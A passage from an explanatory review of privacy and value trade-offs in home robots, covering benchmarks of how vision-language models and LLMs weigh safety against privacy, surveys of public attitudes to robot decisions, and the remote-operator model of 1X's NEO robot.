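A model could pick safety most often just because the scenes offer so many safety actions. Han and colleagues therefore use the Bradley-Terry score, a method for turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. Each value *i* gets a positive number *w<sub>i</sub>*, its worth, and the probability that it beats value *j* is:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *w<sub>i</sub>* / (*w<sub>i</sub>* + *w<sub>j</sub>*)

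Each choice counts as several comparisons between values. If the robot has seven possible actions and the model picks a safety action, that counts as a win for safety over the value behind each of the other six, except any that are also about safety.

Suppose there were only two values, and safety beat privacy in 80 contests out of 100. The researchers add half a win to each side so that a value that never wins doesn't get a worth of zero. Safety's worth is then 80.5 / 20.5, or about 3.93, times that of privacy. They take the natural logarithm of each worth and subtract the average, so the scores are centred on zero. The logarithm of 3.93 is 1.37, which is the gap between the two scores, so safety gets +0.68 and privacy −0.68. With ten values the principle is the same, but a program has to adjust all the worths together until they fit the results as well as possible.

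The difference between two values' scores gives the probability that the model chooses one over the other. In the first set of results, InternVL3-8B scored +0.61 for safety and −0.91 for privacy, a difference of 1.52. Since *e*^1.52 is about 4.57, the scores imply that the model chooses safety over privacy with a probability of 4.57 / 5.57, or about 82%.

The researchers tested ten models that roboticists use. In the first results, safety was among the two highest-scoring values for every model, and privacy and information security were the two lowest. The implied probability that safety beats privacy ranged from 71% to 82%. Accommodation, which means fitting in with people's routines, also tended to score high.

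It is striking that ten models from several developers agreed so closely when nobody had instructed any of them to put safety first. The result does not show that the models are wrong, because most people would probably also put someone's safety ahead of her privacy, at least some of the time, if she may be about to fall. The scores compare the values within a model's choices and do not measure how far those choices are from what the residents would want.

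The models still favoured the safety actions and tended to avoid the privacy ones when the researchers removed the picture, the description of the situation, or both, which left only the list of actions. This is worrying if privacy depends on the setting, as it does in Nissenbaum's account. Standing outside a bathroom door may be respectful in one house and negligent in another, and the robot needs the description to tell the difference.

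### Telling the robot what to put first

An owner who dislikes a model's priorities could tell it to use different ones. Han and colleagues tried this by naming one of the ten norms and asking the model to pick the action that put that norm first. They asked each question five times, with the actions in a different order each time, and took the majority answer.

When the requested norm was the one behind the model's default choice, the models were right 65 to 80% of the time. When the request conflicted with the default, they were right only 13 to 25% of the time. Random choice would have been right about 20% of the time. (There are about seven actions per scene, but more than one can serve the same norm.)

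For comparison, a model that ignored the request and always repeated its default would be right every time the request matched that default and never when it conflicted. The real models did respond to the request, but not very sensibly. They chose the right action about as often as they would have by chance when the request conflicted with their default, and they sometimes switched away from an action that was already right when it matched.

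An instruction matters to an owner when it conflicts with what the robot would do anyway. If the mother tells a robot with one of these models to put her privacy first, it may well keep putting her safety first, and she might not find out until it comes through the door.

One possible explanation is that the models don't understand which value an action serves. To test this, the researchers showed them one action at a time and asked them to name the norm behind it. Recognising the right value did little to help the models choose the right action. In the first set of results, they named the right norm in 35 to 50% of the conflicting cases but picked the right action in only 7 to 17%. The models seem to struggle largely with acting on a priority that goes against the default, although a model that misreads half the actions also has trouble with understanding.

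Further training worked much better than instructions. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the smallest models, on examples from the benchmark that each paired a requested norm with the matching action. On scenes it had not seen, its success rate in the conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. So a small model can learn to follow a stated priority, and a manufacturer could presumably train one to do so fairly cheaply. However, the new scenes came from the same process as the training scenes and were labeled by the same language models, so part of the gain may come from the model learning how those labels work.

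The researchers also gave the trained model a picture from a camera on a real robot arm. The robot was supposed to clean a table, and a person was asleep nearby. When told to put privacy first, the model chose not to clean. This was only one scene. Letting someone sleep fits the view of privacy as seclusion, but it is debatable whether it is a matter of privacy or ordinary consideration.

Some evidence on instructions is more encouraging. *RobotValues*, another version of the study, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the model only two actions to choose from in each scene. Its abstract reports that stated priorities do steer the models' choices, though they sometimes fail to override the defaults. The abstract gives compliance and conformity, but not privacy, as examples of values that the models favour less by default. Two actions are easier to tell apart than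 seven, so the number of options may explain some of the difference in results.

Tests of chatbots also suggest that instructions have a moderate effect. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* reports that adding a detailed ranking of values to a model's standing instructions improved the model's agreement with that ranking by 14%. It also reports that models favoured protective values, such as avoiding harm, more in multiple-choice tests than in open-ended ones, where they shifted towards personal values such as the user's autonomy. RobotValues is a multiple-choice test, so its results may overstate how protective a robot would be when it has to come up with its own actions, though robots may not behave like chatbots.

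### Gaps in the benchmark

The prompt used to generate the scenes limits safety concerns to those that are "low-to-moderate, ordinary, and household-scale", and it excludes situations with one obviously right answer. A later check removed any action that ignored a major danger. The corridor scene would probably have been excluded, because the danger is more than moderate if the man is a burglar. The results are therefore much better evidence of how models weigh privacy against a possible stumble than of how they would weigh it against an attack.

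The scenes also leave out most of the people who might end up with the recording. The same prompt excludes companies, services and agencies as stakeholders, which rules out the robot's manufacturer and the police. It also requires a conflict that a single picture can show, without private memories or facts from outside the scene. A picture of a robot looking at someone in the bath can't show who will watch the video later. The benchmark is therefore better at testing privacy as seclusion than at testing where information goes.

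Some of the privacy actions may have been weak. The language model had to write one action for each of the 17 values, even when a value barely fitted the scene. If a robot finds a heavy box in the middle of the hallway, moving it makes sense, but an action that protects someone's privacy is likely to be a bit contrived. A model that doesn't choose such an action may still give weight to privacy. The filters removed implausible actions but could leave plausible ones that had little to do with the scene.

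Li's list has no norm for autonomy, so GPT-5.4-mini had to label an action like staying outside the bathroom with another norm. It could reasonably have chosen privacy, which the models tended to avoid, or accommodation, which they tended to favour. If it labelled many such actions as accommodation, the scores would understate how much the models respect people's wishes to be left alone.

Han and colleagues compared the automatic checks with the judgements of two of the paper's authors on about 100 samples per stage. Agreement was mostly high, but weakest on whether to accept a whole scenario, with an F1 score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. The people in the scenes are fictional, so they had no say. The Libyan woman is based on a real person's survey answers, but a language model predicted the rest, including what she would think of a robot in her hallway.

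The models only had to name an action, and a robot that correctly chooses to stay nearby can still stand too close or point its camera the wrong way. The models were also open, and most had between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. The researchers left out closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT because they wanted models relevant to robotics. They considered adding Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but running it on more than 8,000 pictures would have cost too much and taken too long. Larger models may follow instructions better, so the 13 to 25% is not necessarily the technology's limit.

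### Do language models recognise a private moment?

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested large commercial models, though without pictures. In *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 scenes in which a home robot sees or hears something private, such as a conversation, a document, a screen or a naked body. They built the scenes from the elements of contextual integrity, varying who was present, where they were, what the robot saw or heard and whether it needed the information for a task. They used a survey of 300 Americans on how often people are alone at home or have guests to make the mix of scenes realistic. No scene mentioned privacy, because that would have revealed what was being tested.

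Another 62 people described how they would like a robot to behave after recording something private. From their answers, the team wrote 14 questions about the robot's behaviour. Some had two options, such as telling people about the recording or keeping quiet, and others had more, such as deleting the data now, later or never. The team added a 15th question on how sensitive the scene was, from 1 to 10. Then 450 Americans each read three scenes and answered all 15 questions from the characters' point of view, giving 27 sets of answers per scene.

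Except in the least sensitive scenes, people most often wanted the robot to switch off its sensors. They mostly accepted that it could keep essential data for a while, but at a sensitivity of 8 or higher they preferred immediate deletion. At every level, they wanted the robot to share data only with the people it directly concerned.

Ten language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3, then answered the same questions. On the questions with two options, six of the ten chose the more protective option every time. People had chosen that option 86.8% of the time, so these six models got the best score in the test, the same score a program would get by always choosing the protective option without reading the scene.

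The difference between the study's two F1 scores shows the problem with the six models, which always chose the protective option. For a question with one answer, the micro F1 score is the share of answers that match people's, which is 0.868 for these models. The macro F1 score is the average of the separate F1 scores for each option. The models get 0.93 for the protective option and 0 for the other, so their macro F1 score is 0.46.

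On the questions with more than two options, the models' answers matched people's 36% to 53% of the time. Their ratings of a scene's sensitivity were off by an average of about three points out of ten.

The team added different information about each person to the prompt. The table shows the average change in percentage points across the ten models.

| Information added | Two options: matching answers (micro F1) | Two options: average over options (macro F1) | More options: matching answers (micro F1) |
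|---|---|---|---|
| The person's general attitudes to privacy | +0.4 | +2.1 | −0.6 |
| Her rating of how sensitive the scene is | −16.5 | +5.0 | −4.3 |
| Both | −6.3 | +5.3 | −0.6 |
| Both, plus all her answers for one other scene | −1.3 | +19.7 | +11.8 |

Knowing that someone cared about privacy in general did little to help the models predict what she wanted in a given scene. Seeing what she had chosen in another scene helped a lot, which suggests that a robot could learn more from one evening with the mother than from a questionnaire. But the models may not have learned much about privacy from the example. Grok 3, the best of them, often just copied it, repeating the person's earlier answers exactly in 42% of the scenes, and in about 90% when only the two-option questions were counted. Copying works as long as people are consistent. When they weren't, Grok 3 sometimes made mistakes it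 hadn't made before seeing the example, for instance by concluding from one relaxed answer that a person would be relaxed about everything.

Even with the example, only Grok 3 and o3 matched people's two-option answers more often than a program that always chooses the protective option would have on the full set of scenes.

These results seem to contradict the ones from RobotValues, since the commercial models protected privacy almost automatically and the models in the robotics test neglected it. The models were different, and some of the commercial ones were far larger, but the questions differed as well. Sullivan and colleagues asked what a robot should do with data it already had, and protecting privacy appeared to require no sacrifice. Deleting a recording never left a person who had fallen without help, for example. In RobotValues, each action that favoured privacy gave up something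 else. The same model could quite possibly recommend deleting every recording and still send the robot through every door.

When little is at stake, it is probably better for a robot to be too careful with data than not careful enough. Sullivan and colleagues mention an earlier test in which GPT-4 revealed information in 39% of the situations where people would have kept it private. But a robot that always protects privacy responds to the situation no more than one that never does. If it deleted the sounds from the bedroom at once and the man turned out to be a burglar, it would have destroyed evidence.

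Using a better model can also reduce privacy. In this study, the closed models generally did better than the open ones, but they run on their makers' servers. The robot therefore has to send a company a description of the scene, even to check whether something, such as a quarrel in a bedroom, is private. Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a device in the home, did worst before it was shown an example. Llama 4 Scout, another open model, did about as well as the large commercial ones, so the gap may close. Sullivan and colleagues suggest training local models to recognise private situations, or at least telling people clearly where their data goes.

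## What people accept from a robot in the home

Manufacturers could base a home robot's priorities on what people say they would accept. Sullivan and colleagues asked Americans what a robot should do with something private it had already recorded. Other researchers have asked which intrusions people would tolerate, and whether they hold a robot, a human and the robot's programmers to the same standard.

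### Freedom, privacy and the rules of the house

In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, Ciupińska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) had participants sit with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. The robot described aloud 30 situations in a home, with actions that violated privacy, freedom or a social norm, some mildly and some more seriously. The researchers recorded which behaviours participants agreed to and how long they took to answer, and collected written reasons for the refusals. They call the method implicit because participants react to particular behaviours instead of stating in a questionnaire how much they value privacy.

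Participants were most willing to tolerate violations of freedom, then privacy, then social norms. When they rejected a behaviour, they wrote about autonomy, data protection and household norms. An earlier version of the study, *From labs to living rooms*, tested only the robot. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a human in its place and found the same order, so the ranking probably isn't a reaction to robots in particular.

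Ciupińska and colleagues conclude that people tend to put social norms ahead of other principles and that designers should take this into account. But the ranking depends on which violations the researchers chose, because there is no common unit for checking that a privacy violation and a norm violation are equally bad. If the freedom scenarios had a robot switching off the television at bedtime and the norm scenarios had it insulting a guest, people would tolerate the first more easily, however much they valued freedom.

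The categories also overlap. On Nissenbaum's account, a privacy violation is a breach of the norms about who may learn what. A robot that opened the mother's bedroom door without knocking would break a rule of the house, intrude on her privacy and override her decision to be left alone. A designer can't use the ranking to choose among these three descriptions, although participants would apparently have been most forgiving if they saw the act as a matter of freedom.

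The response times are harder to interpret. People answered more slowly as the violations became more severe, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental effort. But people usually decide fastest when an answer is obvious, and an outrageous act should be easy to refuse. Perhaps even the severe violations were borderline enough to make people hesitate. If so, a robot that learns from its owner's answers should treat a slow yes as weaker evidence than a quick one.

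*Expectations towards the Morality of Robots*, an overview of three studies, reports that people consider it less acceptable for a robot than for a human to take away someone's autonomy. This seems to conflict with people's tolerance for violations of freedom, but both findings can be true. People may mind a loss of freedom less than a broken norm, whoever is responsible, and still mind it more when a robot is responsible. The seriousness of the case also matters. In an experiment described in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for forcibly medicating a patient. When the robot refused to do so, they judged it at least as favourably as the human.

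To find out what people want a robot to do when two norms conflict, researchers have to ask about the conflict directly. Someone who says she dislikes both robots that lie and robots that hurt people's feelings hasn't said which she would rather live with. In *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed Chinese and American respondents online about how a domestic robot should act in a number of scenarios. They describe the survey as the first to study the relative priorities among norms for home robots, and they wanted the results to help engineers model how a robot should reason about norms. Han and colleagues later used the norms from this survey to sort the actions in RobotValues.

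Comparing countries can help a manufacturer decide whether its robots need different default settings in Shanghai and Chicago. It is less useful within one household, where the people who disagree about the robot usually share a nationality.

### Which relative finds out

*Snitches Get Unplugged*, a study by Levinson, Nippert-Eng and colleagues (2024), describes adolescents' privacy concerns about home robots as "relationally situated", meaning that they depend on which family member would learn what. A girl might not mind her older brother knowing that she has a boyfriend, but mind very much if her father knew. If she had failed an exam, it could be the other way round.

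The smart home in the cannabis example had no way to represent this. It could alert the adults or not, and it treated the two parents as one recipient with one set of norms, so none of its options suited a teenager who would rather face her mother than her father. In the learning systems, a designer gave each action a single privacy score, but a recording of the quarrel about the will could have a much lower score if it went to the mother's son than if it went to her daughter.

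For a companion study, *Our business, not the robot's* (2024), Levinson, McKinney and colleagues invited six families to a workshop about social robots. Parents and children received booklets about Haru, a small expressive robot, in imagined scenes at home. They answered questions about how comfortable they would be with what Haru did, and discussed their answers. The researchers used contextual integrity to choose the scenes, which ranged from shared rooms such as the kitchen to the child's bedroom.

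Parents and children differed in how comfortable they were with the robot collecting and sharing information. The researchers acknowledge that the study is preliminary, and with six families it can't establish how common such differences are. The method may also hide some differences, because a child who doesn't want her mother to know something is unlikely to mention it in a conversation with her mother.

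Even so, differences within such a small group are a reason to doubt any survey that treats the household as one respondent. A parent usually buys the robot and answers the setup questions. If the manufacturer then checks its defaults by asking buyers whether they are satisfied, the answers will again come mostly from parents.

### Mentioning the programmers

Most surveys ask what a robot should do, but the people who write its rules need to know what they should program it to do. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested whether people answer these two questions in the same way.

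The participants were 1,002 adults in the United States, recruited using quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. Each read one version of a story about a mine train that has lost its brakes with four miners on board. If nobody acts, the train will hit a wall and kill all four. A repairman or a repair robot beside the track can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill a fifth miner. Depending on the version, the participant judged the repairman, the robot, a robot programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers who programmed the robot.

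| Who the participant judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

For the engineers, the percentages refer to programming the robot to divert the train.

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, and the small difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. The share who thought the train should be diverted was 13.4 percentage points lower when the story mentioned the engineers than when it described the robot on its own. If people judged these two versions alike, a difference that large would come up by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

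Chen and Xie interpret this as a shift away from counting lives and towards deontological judgement, which assesses an act by whether it respects a rule or duty, such as not killing. The effect was modest, and most participants still favoured diverting the train in every version. The comparison between the engineers and the repairman was inconclusive, with differences of about eight points that fell on or just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

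When the story mentioned the robot's programmers, people applied the stricter standard to both, judging the robot about as strictly as the programmers. This is odd, because participants presumably knew that every robot has programmers. The brief mention seems to have made them consider a fact they would otherwise have ignored.

Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a sacrifice in one terrible situation but object when a company makes it a standing rule, or they may object to giving such a decision to a machine at all. In written answers, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot argued mainly that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot on its own. A language model sorted the answers, and Chen and Xie treat the result as tentative.

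The first explanation matters for anyone who sets a robot's priorities in advance. Suppose a firm has sold 10,000 robots like the one in the mother's corridor, and each hears shouting behind a bedroom door twice a year. If one in 2,000 of these incidents is an attack, a rule to go straight in would send robots into 10 rooms a year where someone is being attacked and 19,990 where no one is. Someone who imagines the robot outside one door may picture the attack and tell it to go in. The engineer who writes the rule faces the same odds, but can hardly avoid thinking about how often the robots will interrupt people who are in no danger.

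A survey that described only the robot could therefore mislead a firm. The firm might find broad support for entering the room, program its robots to do so, and then anger some of the same people when they learned that this was company policy. To avoid this, it could ask about both the robot's action and the policy, then compare the answers. If they differ, the firm still has to choose between them. Chen and Xie distinguish norms for a person in the situation, norms for an AI system, and norms for the people who design one, and they argue that choosing among these is a moral decision that can't be made from the data.

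This result may not apply to privacy. Opening a door on a family quarrel is much less serious than causing a death, and a rule about knocking is much less rigid than a rule against killing. It was also unclear from the story whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. People might be more lenient towards a manufacturer whose vision-language model learned its priorities from millions of pictures, although the manufacturer still chose to sell it.

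### Blame and rescue

In the mine train story, as in many moral dilemmas, one of the choices is to do nothing. If people disapprove of diverting the train, it is unclear whether they object to killing or just prefer inaction. Sundvall and colleagues removed this ambiguity in eight experiments with a total of 3,752 participants.

In the original story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three end up in the water, the boats drift apart, and a lifeguard has time to reach either the pair or the fisherman. The lifeguard is a human in some versions and a robot in others. Saving the pair would save more lives, but the fisherman did nothing wrong.

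Participants judged the robot more favourably when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the two people who had caused the accident. In the first experiment, they marked the robot down for saving the two, but did not mark down a human who made the same choice. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, people wanted the robot to save the larger number. Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the situation.

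Chen and Xie found no such gap between the human and the robot. The different stories may explain the difference in results. Most people already favour saving the four miners, so they can't expect it much more of a robot. The boat story involves a choice between saving more people and saving innocent people, and people seem to forgive a human lifeguard more readily than a robot for choosing wrongly.

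The results would be awkward to apply in a home, because a robot can't save the innocent person first unless it can identify who is innocent. The lifeguard happened to see the crash, but the robot in the corridor heard two people shouting and has no record of who started it. To take the right side, it would need to have been recording before anything went wrong. A designer who followed the public's sense of justice would therefore have a reason to record more of the family's life, which many of the same people might oppose if asked.

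Winfield's laboratory robot would be easier to live with in this respect, because it needed only the positions of the two robots heading for the hole. It had no information about whether either deserved to be there.

### When the robot gives an opinion

A robot that takes part in a conversation can change people's moral views, whereas surveys treat those views as already formed. In *On the Influence of Social Robots During Ethical-Decision Making*, Matarese, Guerrieri and colleagues (2025) had people work through eight ethical dilemmas in person with the robot iCub. In the preliminary results, the robot influenced participants' decisions, especially when they were not very confident in their first answers.

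This fits the conformity Pusceddu and colleagues found when two robotic heads both disagreed with a participant. People also took longer to confirm their answers in those trials. They were labelling deliberately ambiguous pictures. The researchers had 65 volunteers rate 55 sets and kept only the 21 that two different words described about equally well. Participants lost almost nothing by changing an answer, so the result is poor evidence that a robot could talk someone out of a firm conviction.

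Earlier studies disagree on whether people conform to a group of robots. Pusceddu and colleagues cite two in which people did and two in which they didn't. They also cite evidence that younger people conform more, and that people mostly follow a robot's advice when they think little depends on it.

This kind of influence is likely to affect privacy settings, because few people have a firm view on whether a guard should see a silhouette or a video. If the mother agreed to video on the robot's recommendation, the manufacturer could count her as a satisfied customer who had chosen video. The influence could also help her. Pusceddu and colleagues suggest that a robot's disagreement could make people stop and think, for instance when someone is trying to swindle them.

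Politeness can also affect studies in which a robot asks the questions. In the study by Ciupińska and colleagues, iCub described the behaviour that people were supposed to judge, and some may have been too polite to tell it they objected. The replication with a human gives some reassurance about the order of the three values, but less about how much people would really put up with, since they can be polite to humans too.

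### What a survey can justify

If 80% of respondents say that a robot may send a silhouette to a guard, none of them has agreed to have it sent. Most don't own the robot, and their answer doesn't commit them to anything. Consent has to come from the person whose outline it is, and she has to know what she is agreeing to and be able to change her mind. Even if 800 out of 1,000 strangers would have been comfortable in the place of the mother's brother, that doesn't mean he has consented.

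People may also approve of something because they haven't thought about it. *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2023) reports on focus groups about home robots. According to Pusceddu and colleagues, the participants were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values, and so weren't worried about it.

Telling people what a home robot can see doesn't always make them worry about privacy. *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* reports interviews in which seven people had no privacy concerns about the robot, although the interviewers had told them about its cameras and the operators who could connect to it. Two others disliked the idea of someone looking into their homes unannounced. One participant had not thought about privacy, and explained that they would never tell such a machine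 anything they couldn't bear to have exposed. That precaution doesn't cover what the robot sees, for example through an open bathroom door.

The seven were potential users of the robot, and someone who depends on help to get through the day may reasonably care more about the help than about the camera, so their answers should not be dismissed as naive. For a robot designed for them, their answers deserve more weight than those of a much larger group of people who would never need one.

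Many studies survey people other than the person who would live with the robot. In *What should a robot disclose about me?*, mostly younger adults judged what a robot should reveal about an older person it lived with. The researchers point out that some of them may have identified with the visiting son or daughter, whose priorities can differ from those of the person at home. In the case of the mother and her son, such a survey could measure the son's opinion instead of the mother's.

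Even a perfect sample would not settle the moral question, because a majority can be sincere and well informed about their own lives and still be wrong about someone else's. Most people have never been afraid of anyone they live with, and they may see no harm in a robot that tells a husband when his wife left the house and who visited her. For a woman planning to leave a violent husband, those reports could be the most dangerous thing the robot does.

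Coggins, in a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology on social robots, privacy and housework, says one problem with robots that follow norms is the tyranny of the majority. Another is pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately reject a norm but follow it because they believe everyone else supports it. A robot that learned from their behaviour would help to preserve the norm. A robot could also still be enforcing a norm years after the family had dropped it.

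A firm that ignores these studies still has to choose its default settings, and it will rely on the intuitions of its engineers, who are a smaller and less varied sample than any of those above. Surveys can at least reveal people the designers forgot. For example, designers who had talked to adolescents first would probably not have designed a smart home in which the only privacy norm protects customers from the police.

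Vignettes are also the only practical way to study some situations, such as a burglar attacking somebody's mother, because researchers can't stage them. *What should a robot disclose about me?* advises caution in applying its results to real homes, but cites evidence that studies in which people imagine a robot can produce the same results as laboratory experiments with a real one.

*CONFIDANT* (2022) used such data to build a controller that helps a robot decide what it may repeat. Online participants judged 58 scenes written for the study, all of people talking. Sixteen involved a likely privacy violation, such as someone passing on a secret because they cared more about telling it than about the person it concerned. The other 42 were ordinary conversations adapted from film scripts. The ordinary conversations matter because a robot trained only on betrayals might learn never to repeat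 anything.

A controller like this could give the mother's robot the kind of initial estimate that helped trust in the experiments by Bhat and colleagues. But the robot should give up the estimate as soon as she tells it something different. The robot could also use how much people in the data disagree, which an average doesn't show. If nearly everyone objects to a robot repeating what it heard in a bedroom, it can keep quiet without asking her, but if people are evenly split, it should ask.

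Sending an unwanted silhouette is also a more serious mistake than asking an unnecessary question. Suppose the 80% who accept the silhouette are typical of the firm's customers. If the robot asks before it sends anything, four in five customers answer a question they didn't need. If it doesn't ask, one in five has a guard looking at her outline against her wishes. It therefore makes sense for the robot to take widespread objection as a reason not to record or share, without taking widespread approval as permission.

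This rule is less helpful when someone may need rescuing. A robot that did nothing without the mother's agreement would protect her privacy on ordinary nights, but it would leave her alone with an attacker if she had never said whether she agreed. In that case, what most people say they would want is probably the best evidence the robot has, and a good reason to knock.

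## Home robots that send video to remote operators

A robot that cannot work out what to do can hand control to a person. In teleoperation, someone at a distance controls the robot and sees through its cameras. An operator can notice that a glass is about to fall or that a cat is asleep on the stairs, even in a house the robot's developers never saw. This can help prevent accidents, but it requires letting a stranger see inside the home.

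The US company 1X openly sells its humanoid robot NEO on these terms. It opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms, and has two wide-angle cameras in its head and four microphones.

### When a person takes over

According to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch announcement, the owner gives NEO a list of chores and a time to do them. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely. 1X expects NEO to learn from the session and need less help the next time.

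1X's product page for *NEO* states that the robot works autonomously by default, which may be true but misleading about the early months. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged in an interview that remote operators would do most of the work at first. NEO can fetch things and switch off lights by itself, but few people would buy a $20,000 robot for those tasks alone.

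*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes one of the first trials of the home robot NEO by a journalist. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it the whole time, so having a human operator evidently doesn't rule out accidents.

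Some of NEO's physical safety measures don't reduce privacy. Its body is soft and its movements use little energy. Børnich has said that it won't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, so nobody has to watch it handle such objects. But each of these limits also rules out chores that people might want done. To make the robot more useful without more accidents, the company has to improve its software or have someone watch.

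Better software will probably not replace the operators soon. In September 2026, 1X's competitor Figure reported that its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. That is a large improvement, but the robots still failed almost half the trials. 1X's latest model generates a short video of how a chore should look and converts it into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model needs about 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement.

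Other companies rely on operators too. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has told customers that most tasks will need teleoperation, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. When Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks for guests at an event in October 2024, people controlled them part of the time. Elon Musk did not mention this on stage, whereas 1X tells its customers about its operators before they pay.

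An article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should go further and market NEO as a way for people to work remotely, cleaning homes and hotels from miles away. That would be more realistic than promising autonomy within a few years. It would also make strangers' access to the home permanent, whereas 1X presents the remote operators as temporary.

### What the operator sees

The experts are 1X employees who work in the United States. They see the home from about the height of an adult's eyes. 1X offers owners five main controls, and each has gaps:

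| Control | What it should prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The owner books each session and lets the operator in by voice or phone | Operators connecting whenever they like | What they see once connected |
| Lights on the robot's ears change colour | Secret control by a person | People who can't see the lights or don't know the colours |
| The software blurs people | Operators recognising someone or seeing her undressed | Letters, medicines, family photos, the state of the kitchen |
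| The owner marks areas as off limits | The robot entering a bedroom or bathroom | Chores and emergencies in those rooms |
| The owner opts out of data sharing | 1X using the recordings to improve its robots | The operator's live view during a session |

These are the company's promises, and only an independent test could show how well the controls work. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it even when no operator is connected.

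Accounts of the last control differ. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers have to accept a "contract" that lets employees see into their homes and control the robot, and it quotes Børnich as saying that 1X can't improve the product without their data. SMARTmania calls this a kind of social contract but adds that nobody has to share data for improving the robot. These accounts can both be right, since owners can refuse to let 1X reuse their data, but if they also refuse the operators, the robot can do only simple things.

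Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data the owner gives up. This resembles the weight *w* that a robot could learn from the mother's choices, except that 1X decides how many chores she loses for each piece of information she withholds. A better model could change that rate even if her values stayed the same.

### The person who owns the robot may not live with it

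Suppose the son replaces the robot in his mother's house with a NEO. As the owner, he books the operators, marks the rooms that are off limits and decides about data sharing. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), whoever places the order consents to the company's privacy policy, but his mother didn't place the order. He could book an expert to fold the laundry on Tuesday morning, when she is usually still in her dressing gown. If someone had taught her the colours, she could tell from the lights on the robot's ears that a person was controlling it. Her visiting brother probably wouldn't know that the lights meant anything.

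The son can also control the robot himself. According to the product page, owners can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. The mother may be less bothered by an employee she will never meet than by her son steering the robot through her kitchen and counting the wine bottles. The household exemption in data protection law may leave her with little recourse against him.

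A son's remote access to his mother's robot could help her during a burglary at two in the morning, because the experts work only by appointment. If the robot woke him, he could put on his headset, use the robot to knock on her bedroom door and listen to her answer. But if he had marked the bedroom as off limits at her request, the robot could not go in even if he saw smoke coming from under the door. 1X could allow an exception for emergencies, but it would have to decide who can declare one, since an anxious son might do so often.

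Defenders of remote operators reply that people already give up some privacy whenever they call a plumber or a cleaner, as BGR notes. This is a fair point, and someone who finds it humiliating to be washed by a relative may prefer a stranger. But a resident can see a plumber, notice when he looks at her letters and tell him to stop. She can't see a remote operator or tell which part of the picture he is looking at.

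### Who has a NEO

Few people outside 1X seem to have lived with the robot, so it is hard to judge how these controls work in practice. The company planned its first US deliveries for 2026 and expansion to other countries from 2027. At the end of April 2026 it started production at a factory in Hayward, California, which it says can initially make up to 10,000 robots a year. 1X says customers reserved the first year's output within five days, although a reservation requires only a refundable $200 deposit. SMARTmania reports that employees had priority for the robots made in the first weeks.

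By August, Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, said the company had started its first consumer deployments. That autumn, Market Business News more cautiously described the delivery dates as plans, not evidence of widespread use. So some customers may have had a NEO at home by late 2026, but the reservations don't show how many. The employees' homes are also a poor test of the privacy controls, because someone who works for 1X knows what the lights mean, may know the operator, and has a reason not to complain.

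### Hiding part of the picture

Engineers began studying how to limit an operator's view about a decade before NEO went on sale. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) starts from the premise that an operator needs to see enough to do the job, while the resident wants to reveal as little as possible. The researchers surveyed people about privacy and found that they wanted protection from operators and preferred some video filters to others. They then had participants carry out a task through different filters and, for the task they studied, identified one that protected privacy reasonably well and still let the operator work.

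*Using Video Manipulation to Protect Privacy in Remote Presence Systems* (Hubers and colleagues, 2015) explains why a robot needs privacy filters more than a video call does. Before a call, people can move anything embarrassing out of the camera's view, but a remote operator can drive a robot around the sofa and see it. Hubers and colleagues tested several ways of altering the video and assessed how much each one hid and whether operators could still do their task. *Privacy, Utility, and Cognitive Load in Remote Presence Systems* (Klow and colleagues, 2017) examines how three filters that alter the whole image affected what operators could make out while steering a robot.

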